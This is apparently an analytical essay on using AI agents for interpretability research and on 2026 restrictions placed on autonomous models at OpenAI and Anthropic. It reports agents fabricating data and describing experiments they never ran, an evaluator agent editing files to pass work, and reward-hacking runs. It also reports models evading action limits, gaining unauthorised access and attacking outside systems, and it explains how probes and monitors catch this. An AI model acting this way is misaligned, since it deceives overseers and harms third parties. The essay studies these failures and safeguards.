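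The third case study used these heads to improve answers. Mechanist trained a small classifier to recognise the type of question, then amplified the matching heads. Accuracy rose by 15.3, 8.8 and 3.5 points on three sizes of Pythia, while hints in the prompt added at most 3.1 points. In the fourth, Mechanist steered the DNA model Evo 2 with a feature for alpha helices, a common protein structure. The predicted helix content of 900 generated sequences rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, while steering with a random feature produced no gain. Mechanist found the helix feature by searching existing descriptions for an Evo 2 SAE, so the autonomous system still relied on earlier labelling.

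These studies include real interventions and sensible controls, but their conclusions sometimes go further than the results. Wang and colleagues write that both kinds of belief failure are widespread in GPT, Gemini and Claude models, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the factual question correctly at least 99.6% of the time. The biggest improvement in the third study was in the smallest Pythia model, where Mechanist had not found a clean set of belief heads, so it is weak evidence for the mechanism. The paper's main text also lists the teacher in the laboratory study as Qwen3.5-9B, while its appendix lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The discrepancy matters because the standard experiment starts the teacher and student from the same base model.

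Most checks on the findings were automated. One of the four agents, running on the same Claude Opus 4.7 as the others, did the verification, and GPT-5.4 did the review. Three human experts scored a different exercise, in which Mechanist, Claude Code and an earlier system called AI Scientist each tried to test the central claims of 16 published papers without seeing the papers. The experts rated Mechanist 9 to 13 points above Claude Code in each of four areas, including use of data and analysis of results. The gaps were smaller when language models did the scoring.

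Mechanist's lead may be partly due to its method library. When an experiment called for a particular steering technique, Mechanist used it, while Claude Code substituted a more familiar one. Mechanist also tuned the steering strength on separate data, while Claude Code used a fixed value. Fixed methods may therefore be worth keeping as tools for agents to call. The comparison doesn't isolate the library's effect, because Mechanist also had verification and revision stages.

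Mechanist can run without people, but Wang and colleagues recommend using it as a co-scientist, with people setting its goals and criteria. They call human involvement an important safeguard for the reliability of the findings.

### Why agreement with published papers is weak evidence

One way to test an interpretability agent is to give it a problem people have already solved. Haklay and colleagues did this with six published circuit analyses, including the 18 attention heads that GPT-2 uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John. They gave the agent each circuit's components and asked it to explain what each one does and group those that do the same job. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the descriptions in the original paper.

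The agent and the system that reads a fixed batch of results in a single pass both did fairly well by this measure. Neither was consistently better, even though the agent made 6,382 tool calls over the whole experiment. Haklay and colleagues then examined what the measure rewarded and found several reasons to distrust it.

Published explanations can be wrong or incomplete. One paper describes an attention head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

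The models may also have seen the published answers in training. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the Mary and John circuit, without any experiments, it listed specific heads by layer and number, along with their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit. Claude's ordinary output didn't reveal this, because it never mentioned recognising the task, rarely used the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes. On another task, it could guess an algorithm close to the published one without running anything. Researchers have explained only a few simple behaviours through circuit analysis, so there are few plausible answers.

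To see whether the systems used the evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted it. They replaced each experimental result with the mixture

(1 − α) · original + α · scrambled,

where the scrambled version has the same values in random order. A system that was reciting from memory should be unaffected. Both systems got much worse once α passed 0.7, so they did depend on the data. They hardly changed at lower values, which could mean that the pattern was still visible through the noise or that memory filled the gaps. Memorisation can't explain everything, but the test doesn't show how much it does explain.

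Comparing only final answers also misses the agent's main advantage, which is that it can test its answer on new cases. It wrote new sentences to find out whether a head's behaviour carried over, for example by changing the verb or replacing people with companies. The single-pass system could not do this, but it gets the same mark if it produces the same description.

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, then swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. An attention head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it reads (KQ) and another that determines what information it passes on (OV). The researchers swap each set separately and measure how far the predicted next-word probabilities move, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when nothing changes. The distance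 between two heads is

dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV).

A grouping is good if heads are close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
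| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping but usually did worse than the published groups. The agent did better than the single pass on two circuits and worse on three, mostly by less than the variation between runs. So a measure that doesn't use the published answers still shows no clear benefit from autonomy, at least for Claude Opus 4.1 on circuits whose components were already known.

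The new measure tests whether heads belong together, but not whether the description of what they do is true, so a system could group the name-copying heads correctly and still describe their function wrongly. On the Pythia version of the Mary and John circuit, the score was almost uncorrelated with agreement with the published groups. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept. A team could still use it to pick the most coherent grouping from several runs of the same analysis without asking an expert.

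### Checking what the code did

Agents that write up their own studies can also report work they never did. Chenhao Tan (2025) gave examples in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about his group's work at the University of Chicago. Some agents claimed to have run ablation studies, in which a researcher removes a component to see what changes, but their code contained none. Others reported causal validation without running a causal test. In one study of the Mary and John type, the agent's "validation" only checked whether a component appeared in a list the agent had been given, without running the model.

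His group's solution was another agent, MechEvalAgent, which *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes. It receives the research plan and code as well as the final report, and runs three kinds of check. For coherence, it checks whether the code follows the plan and whether the results support the conclusions. For reproducibility, a fresh agent that hasn't seen the report reruns the study from the plan and code, and another compares the results. For generalisation, an agent tries the finding on a new model, new data or a related task, with up to three attempts to find a suitable one.

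One evaluation checked 30 studies for coherence and reproducibility. Agents had produced ten replications of known results and ten investigations of open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories from published human research. Eighty percent of the studies failed at least one coherence check, and over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check.

The second figure sounds worse than it is, because a single failure is enough to count, the checklist includes redundant code, and the agents often fixed their early crashes soon afterwards. The coherence failures are more worrying. In 23.3% of the studies, important choices or conclusions lacked adequate justification. One agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the known explanation of the Mary and John circuit, even though the circuit it had isolated retained −4.2% of the model's normal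 performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion, the same problem that Haklay and colleagues found.

In another study, an agent claimed to have found the circuit that recognises unanswerable questions, but removing that circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. In a third, the agent tested its circuit on only the first 20 examples and did not report this. A replication on the full data gave a correlation of 0.72 instead of 0.66, so the shortcut had made the result look worse.

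One published repository of human research also lacked the code for two experiments described in its paper, a test of robustness to attacks and an analysis of internal activations. But researchers may run an experiment and leave its code out of the release. The full record of an agent's run is available, so when an experiment is missing from it, as in the cases in Tan's talk, that is much stronger evidence that the experiment never happened.

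MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers identified, and 51 that they missed. The comparison somewhat favours it because Bai and colleagues ran it three times and recorded a failure if any run reported one, while only one person reviewed each study. Still, the reviewers rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average. Its agreement with them fell from over 80% to about 45% when it could not run the code.

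Human reviewers took 2.2 hours per study on average, so one person could check about 18 in a 40-hour week. MechEvalAgent usually took under half an hour to evaluate an agent's study. Working teams also report a review backlog, and the faster evaluator would relieve some of the pressure to drop human review. However, in early runs it sometimes edited the files it was evaluating to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter prompts and file restrictions nearly eliminated the problem. The reviewers also found 20 issues that it missed, including a figure that an agent presented as an average over a whole task but took from only one part. Tan acknowledged in his talk that his group did not know how to evaluate the evaluator.

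### Research with and without a score

Two studies of AI research outside interpretability suggest why agents have so much difficulty running whole studies. Both used Claude Opus 4.8 but had very different results.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing power and internet access to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions. They reviewed the agent's papers, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and clearly rejected both.

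The agents did all the engineering without help. Their initial ideas were close to those of the human researchers, but the agents tested these ideas on small hand-made or hand-picked datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that, although they finished with more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers criticised the drafts dozens of times and raised many of the objections the human authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

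Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But a second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software, went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) got much better results. Their agents tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one GPU, and received a score before proposing the next.

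Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. For each benchmark, the agents learned what fraction of the possible improvement they had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would close half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%.

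The best methods reduced all ten behaviours, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark that the agents never saw and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven behaviours for which those researchers had made proposals. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general ability. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest, because each researcher submitted a plan without being able to test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results.

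The two studies' results most likely differed because Chen's agents had a numerical score. They could try something, see the number go up or down, and keep whatever worked, so a poor choice wasted half an hour of computing. Kirgis's agents received plenty of feedback, but it came as criticism, and they had to work out which change would address it and whether to start again. Other differences probably mattered too: the studies used different software and allowed different numbers of attempts, and one required a publishable paper while the other required only a working method. Both studies used the same model, so the gap is hard to attribute to raw ability.

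People had already done much of the difficult thinking for Chen's agents by choosing the behaviours and validating the benchmarks. The agents could not see the test questions, and improvements from training on a single benchmark didn't carry over. Before every run, another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code against a short paper in which the agent had described its method. The agent could not change that paper after seeing the results. This guards against the kind of invented experiment that Tan described. Even so, 2.4% of 1,601 runs involved cheating, such as resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score or hiding the use of benchmark data. Chen and colleagues excluded the cases they detected.

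Some interpretability work could use the same arrangement. Two of Mechanist's case studies had results that a computer could measure: the accuracy of a model's answers in one, and the predicted helix content of a model's proteins in the other. An agent could try hundreds of ways to steer a model and keep the best, if people withheld some of the tests from it. The agent's explanation of the effect could still be wrong, since a method can work for reasons its inventor misunderstands.

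Explanations have no comparable score. A poor substitute has already led feature-labelling agents to reword their answers instead of gathering evidence, and scoring agents by their agreement with published papers can reward them for remembering those papers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could fail even if no AI system sabotages the work. On tasks that are hard to supervise, compelling results could contain errors that both people and agents miss, which would leave developers confident in an unsafe system. In Kirgis's study, the researchers knew the subject well enough to see at once that the papers were poor. A team that asks an agent why a new frontier model behaves oddly usually has no such expert, because nobody has answered the question before.

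## What interpretability teams say they use, and why

A team that has to explain a new frontier model's odd behaviour before its release has too few experts and too little time. Amdahl's law suggests that such a team will hand the work to agents even if it can't check their results fast enough. The best test would be usage logs showing how many agent runs a team starts and how many hours its people spend reading the results, but interpretability teams don't publish such logs. They publish essays and updates about their own work, and many of these teams belong to companies that sell AI models or interpretability tools.

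### Goodfire's move to unsupervised runs

Goodfire gives the most detailed account. Its researchers and engineers all use AI tools every day, and it built the unsupervised version of Scribe so that they could try many approaches at once. Trying several approaches in parallel suits research better than programming, where several agents writing the same software mostly waste effort.

Goodfire credits much of Scribe's usefulness to the notebook. Most coding agents write a script and run it from the top, so they can spend several minutes reloading the model after each trivial error. In a notebook, the agent can rerun only the faulty lines. Agents that use scripts also leave behind near-identical files with confusing names. Scribe's notebooks keep code, results and commentary together under a timestamp and a short title, which makes them easier for people to review.

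Scribe also found a direction in an image model's weights that could be used to reduce unwanted memorisation, and neurons that let GPT-2 recite the digits of pi. Goodfire values the breadth of its agents' knowledge too. For example, Evo 2 behaves differently on the DNA sequences TAA, TAG and TGA, which might look arbitrary to a machine-learning specialist, but an agent recognises them as the codons that mark the end of a protein. This knowledge comes from the general model, not from Scribe's freedom to run code, so a labeller like Delphi would have it too if it ran on the same model. Goodfire chose these examples itself and gives no failure rate.

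Scribe's mistakes tend to make results look better than they are. When a bug stopped an agent from getting real results, the agent sometimes made up data and drew the figure it expected to see. Agents described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", although guessing scores about 0.5 on a balanced yes-or-no task. Some wrote up the one input in a hundred that worked. Others mistook a suspicious result caused by a bug, such as 100% accuracy, for a breakthrough.

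Goodfire traces these errors to the lack of anything like a software test. A programming agent can run its tests until they pass, but an agent running an experiment has to judge when a result looks too good to be true and when to accept a negative one. Goodfire thinks people learn this judgment through experience and that current models lack it, though it expects many of the errors to go away as models improve.

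In the meantime, Goodfire added critics to check its agents' work. One kind reads a finished experiment and lists errors and weaknesses in the method. Another watches a run in progress and steps in when the agent seems to be taking a shortcut. A researcher can also discuss a session with a second model while it is running. In one case GPT-5 found an error in Claude Sonnet 4's experiment code by reading the transcript. It makes sense to use a different model, because two copies of the same model are more likely to miss the same mistake. Goodfire's move towards autonomy therefore created a new specialised job, checking experiments, although the critic doesn't interpret any model itself.

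People still do the final check, and unread results pile up into a backlog Goodfire calls validation debt. It considers this debt "shallow" in research because an unread experiment doesn't stop a researcher from working on a related question. Programmers who don't understand the code their agents wrote, by contrast, can't easily change it by hand, so they have to keep using the agents.

That makes a backlog easier to tolerate as long as nobody builds on the unread results, and it could explain why a team would keep starting runs it has no time to read. However, Goodfire's researchers often launch parallel follow-up runs straight after an experiment succeeds. If the original success came from a bug, ten follow-ups may all rest on the same mistake.

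Goodfire's experience supports part of the prediction. It gave its agents more autonomy while naming human checking as the main bottleneck. But it kept human review, and it doesn't mention a deadline or a shortage of staff as a reason for the change. It tells its staff to try agents for at least a few weeks, but sees no point in forcing the tools on people who get no results from them. It says researchers now spend more of their time planning, writing down decisions and reviewing agents' work, but not whether their reviewing hours have grown as fast as the number of runs.

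### Explained neurons in 2023 and 2026

Nick Cammarata worked on OpenAI's 2023 neuron project and is now at Goodfire. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he claims that researchers can now understand most neurons in modern models directly, without first splitting the activations into features.

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to have several unrelated functions. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron because they rarely interfere. If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before studying the network, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one way to do that. Cammarata helped popularise this view but now thinks he and others misread the evidence.

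Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. He calls the usual cause of such mixtures recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

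Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model. Working with modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons examined | All 307,200 | A random 500 |
| Who wrote the explanations | GPT-4 | Cammarata, with modern AI tools |
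| What counted as success | A high score when GPT-4 used the explanation to predict activations | One main meaning |
| Share that succeeded | 1.7% | About 70% |

Sampling error can't explain the difference, since a sample of 500 is accurate to about four percentage points. But the tools, the person's role and the definition of success all changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from agents.

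Better tools probably account for some of it. In 2023 OpenAI found that scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and also when GPT-4 revised its explanation after testing counterexamples it had thought of. A current model that can run its own tests has both advantages. Cammarata recommends running experiments "at agentic scale" to check explanations. He describes a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. It looked like an arbitrary mixture until he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr" in them. A person might give up and call such a neuron polysemantic, but a language model can decode and translate the text in seconds.

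Agents contributed little to other results in the essay. Cammarata says he had seen the pictures hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what they had in common and recognised the V shape. He once found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, but now counts 99% to 100% of them as easily interpretable. He attributes that gain to changes other researchers had made to the network's architecture to help deep layers learn.

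The definition of success also loosened in at least one respect. In 2023 an explanation had to predict the neuron's activations. The label "iy" would not predict activity on "do it yourself", but Cammarata allows a neuron with one main job to have small related offshoots. The central claim as given in *I Can See Everything*, thezvi's long commentary on the essay, also allows for some other use of weak activations. If neurons resemble the SAE features that Parkhamchuk and Payne studied, where weak activations made up nearly all of the total, a researcher could correctly identify a neuron's main job and still leave most of its activity unexplained.

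A looser definition isn't necessarily worse. The human experts in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study wrote explanations that passed manual tests but scored badly with an automatic scorer. The 2023 figure also depends on OpenAI's cut-off. OpenAI reported just over 1,000 neurons scoring at least 0.8, about a third of one percent, whereas 1.7% would be about 5,200 neurons.

Two tests on the same 500 neurons would separate the causes. The first is to score the new explanations with the 2023 method, which would show how much the tools and Cammarata's own effort had improved them. The second is to apply the new definition to GPT-4's old explanations, which OpenAI released for every neuron. If many of the old explanations named the neuron's main job, the agents' contribution would be smaller than the jump from 1.7% to 70% suggests.

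### Objections to the essay

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Nanda also worries about completeness. Hindustan Times gives his example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires with a neuron for socks, could form part of a plan to take over the world. Someone who labelled both neurons correctly would still miss the plan.

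Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, another AI safety group, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch. Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be right, because naming what each neuron responds to is a much smaller task than working out how millions of neurons produce an answer together.

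Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. A neuron can activate in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction is called a pole. His preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, suggest that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because both the model and the definition changed. Even Dean Ball, in his hopeful response *The Beauty of Something Grown* on Hyperdimensional, accepts that Cammarata "may well not be right".

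Commercial interests make the essay's reception harder to interpret. Goodfire sells interpretability software and was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Some of the warmest public reactions came from OpenAI staff. thezvi quotes an observer who said the enthusiasm came from people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability, while interpretability researchers called the essay "fine". Praise from a possible buyer is weak evidence that Cammarata is right, though none of this shows that he is wrong.

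Cammarata prefers experiments on the network itself to extracting a list of features through a second model, such as an SAE. If he is right, the SAE might lose out rather than the labelling assistant. He also argues that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the part one cares about, because each explained neuron narrows down the explanations of its neighbours. Understanding the whole network this way would require labels for every neuron. At the prices Parkhamchuk and Payne paid for their agent, labelling 500 neurons would cost $195 to $850, which almost any team could afford. Labelling all of GPT-2 XL would cost $120,000 to $522,000, and frontier models are far larger, so a cheap labeller would probably still label most of the neurons.

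### Shorter horizons at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Two of the largest interpretability teams have changed what they work on. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team had given up its ambition to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now works on problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well and that it is best placed to solve, and it measures its progress with experiments.

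Disappointment with narrow tools was part of the background to this change. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how different teams mapped the features of the same model and got different results. When researchers tried to use the maps for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did at least as well. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) therefore lost ground to simpler tools, not to more autonomous ones as the argument about agents predicts.

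The pragmatic turn might still favour agents indirectly, because a problem with a measurable result gives an agent something to work towards. Chen and colleagues' agents did well under those conditions. A team that replaces the question "how does this model work?" with "does this method catch more bad replies?" makes its work easier to automate, even if unintentionally.

Anthropic gave its reasons a year later, in Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but over the past year has moved towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic science on how models think and how training shapes them.

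One reason is a growing need to investigate incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic's interpretability team has put considerable effort into finding out why, including after recent cybersecurity incidents and an incident during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. Lindsey says these cases often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation led it to act.

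Investigations are urgent and each one is different, so a general agent that can rerun the model under many conditions has an obvious advantage over a tool built for one job. Deadlines also leave less time for human review. But Lindsey wants the results to be clear to the public, which makes that review harder to drop. Somebody at Anthropic has to vouch for an explanation of why Claude attacked a stranger's computer, and that is hard to do without reading the evidence.

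Lindsey's other main reason is that developers may soon learn less by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that improving, testing and deploying white-box monitoring has become more urgent. This argument relies more on the need for such tools than on their record, since activation readers have so far given agents little help on ordinary behaviour.

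Both statements are good evidence that teams have less time. They are weaker evidence about how teams use assistants, because a team can change its research problems without changing who or what runs the experiments.

According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed short-term agreements with four independent assessors, including Goodfire, on 16 November 2026. Although Goodfire's platform began as a tool for research agents, the company will also place interpretability researchers at OpenAI. It will use the platform to examine models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI had previously considered buying Goodfire. Another assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months.

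### How much research Claude leads at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising the work. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that a critic, Nathan Calvin, counted the 26% figure against the company.

The figure covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, with no separate rate for interpretability. That rate could be higher because interpretability experiments involve a lot of code and often run on small models, or lower because Anthropic's investigations rarely produce a score that an agent can optimize. Even a high rate wouldn't show whether agents had replaced narrow tools or had started using them.

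By Amdahl's law, if the 26% measured researchers' time and Claude's part took no time, Anthropic's research would go at most 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. In one of its notes, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, considers it plausible that AI more than doubles what Anthropic's researchers achieve. If that is right, much of the gain must come from Claude's help with work that people still lead. An interpretability team could therefore be saving a great deal of time with agents even if its researchers choose every question.

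In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff use its models. METR objected to the number of respondents, the coarseness of the questions and the way they were framed, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked ways AI could speed up research substantially. According to thezvi, METR later questioned a risk report's methodology again but agreed that the risk was low.

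METR's criticism was about the overall risk from automated AI research, not interpretability, but it applies just as well to what interpretability teams report. Goodfire's researchers may be right that agents save them time, but people are poor judges of this, and Goodfire has given no measurements to compare with their impressions.

*AI #193*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's amended S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic says it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Companies use these filings to warn investors about risks, so they have reason to mention developments that may never happen. This warning may also appeal to investors. Logs of who started, ran and checked each experiment would be better evidence than either the filing or the 26% figure.

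### Tools that run on every response

White-box monitoring is the clearest case where a team has reason to keep a narrow tool. The simplest kind is the linear probe. Astral Codex Ten explains it with an imaginary model that has three neurons. A researcher records the activations while the model processes text about cats, and their average comes out as (0.8, 0, 0.35). This average defines a direction *w*. To check new text, the probe multiplies its activations *h* by *w* and adds up the results:

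score = *w* · *h* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + *w*₃*h*₃.

Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) score 0.70, so the text is probably about cats. Activations of (0.1, 0.9, 0) score only 0.08. A deception monitor would work the same way, using examples of deceptive and honest replies instead of examples about cats, and would raise an alarm when the score exceeded a threshold.

Probes take little compute. Llama 3.3 70B, the model Sheshadri and colleagues used for their planted behaviours, has about 8,000 activations per token at each layer of its residual stream, so a probe at one layer needs about 8,000 multiplications per token. Running the model takes roughly 70 billion. A developer can therefore run probes on every response. An activation oracle is about as large as the model it reads, so using one on every response would add a large share of the compute needed to generate the responses.

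Using an agent to check a million responses would be prohibitively expensive. The investigator in Karvonen and colleagues' study cost about $1.90 per case, which would come to $1.9 million. Suppose that 100 of the million responses are deceptive, and that a probe detects 90 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,090 responses, and an agent could investigate all of them for about $2,100. These error rates are invented, and investigating a frontier model would cost more, but the cost of checking everything with an agent would increase in the same proportion. Only about one in twelve flagged responses would be deceptive, so the developer would need both the probe and something more capable to check what it flags.

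A probe also takes no actions, so a developer could keep it running while the developer's agents were suspended. It returns a result in the time the model takes to write a reply, whereas an agent that reruns a model dozens of times reports long after the user has read the reply.

A probe is limited because someone has to decide in advance what it should look for. Cammarata thinks "deception" is a useful starting point but probably covers many smaller mechanisms, which researchers would find only by examining the network. He expects mapping the whole network first to be easier than extracting a vague concept from neurons that nobody understands. Agents could do much of that mapping, which might lead to better probes.

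## Restrictions on autonomous agents in 2026, and how long they lasted

Between the spring and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their most capable models from working on their own. Gwern had acknowledged that fear of disaster might slow the adoption of agents, and for a while it did. The pauses are rare evidence of whether a company will take back autonomy it has already granted while its rivals keep going.

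### OpenAI's summer pauses

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company paused limited internal use of a model that could work on one problem for days without help, after finding that it kept getting around the limits on its actions. The post doesn't give the pause's start date or length, but access had been back for several weeks by the time it was published.

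Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Earlier controls checked one action at a time, but a series of harmless-looking steps can lead to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

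This is close to Karnofsky's path to autonomy, in which people give up a review step only after they have evidence. However, OpenAI designed the test and judged the results itself.

OpenAI imposed a second set of restrictions after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with possible internet access. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one.

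For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the model's behaviour and the safeguards. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*.

The new monitoring system resembles the combination described in the previous section, of a probe that takes little compute and an investigator that takes more. Detectors read the model's activations at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. If these raise an alert of the highest priority, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers,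 and requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as its Sol models. Many of OpenAI's agents can therefore now run only if a narrow tool is reading their activations.

### Anthropic's evaluations and training environments

Anthropic's restrictions followed the discovery that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. Both had resumed by that date. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, so the outside evaluations probably stopped for less than six weeks.

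The evaluations resumed under stricter conditions. Outside evaluators now have to check that the test environment is sealed before each evaluation, state in the prompt what is off limits, and monitor the model as it works. For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model trains, for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed human review and others needed a better classifier. The staged restart suggests that Anthropic set conditions for resuming, not just a date.

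An earlier freeze at Anthropic is more relevant to Amdahl's law. By spring, the company was producing training environments faster than its staff could check the ones its software had flagged. In April it stopped all changes to these environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass it. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use during the freeze. Anthropic slowed production to let review catch up, whereas the economic pressure Gwern describes would be expected to lead a company to cut review. Some flawed environments still stayed in training because reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

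### The September pause and the November release

On 20 September, a research model in training at OpenAI gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. In response, OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

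During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting. It also cut off internet access during training. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds.

OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

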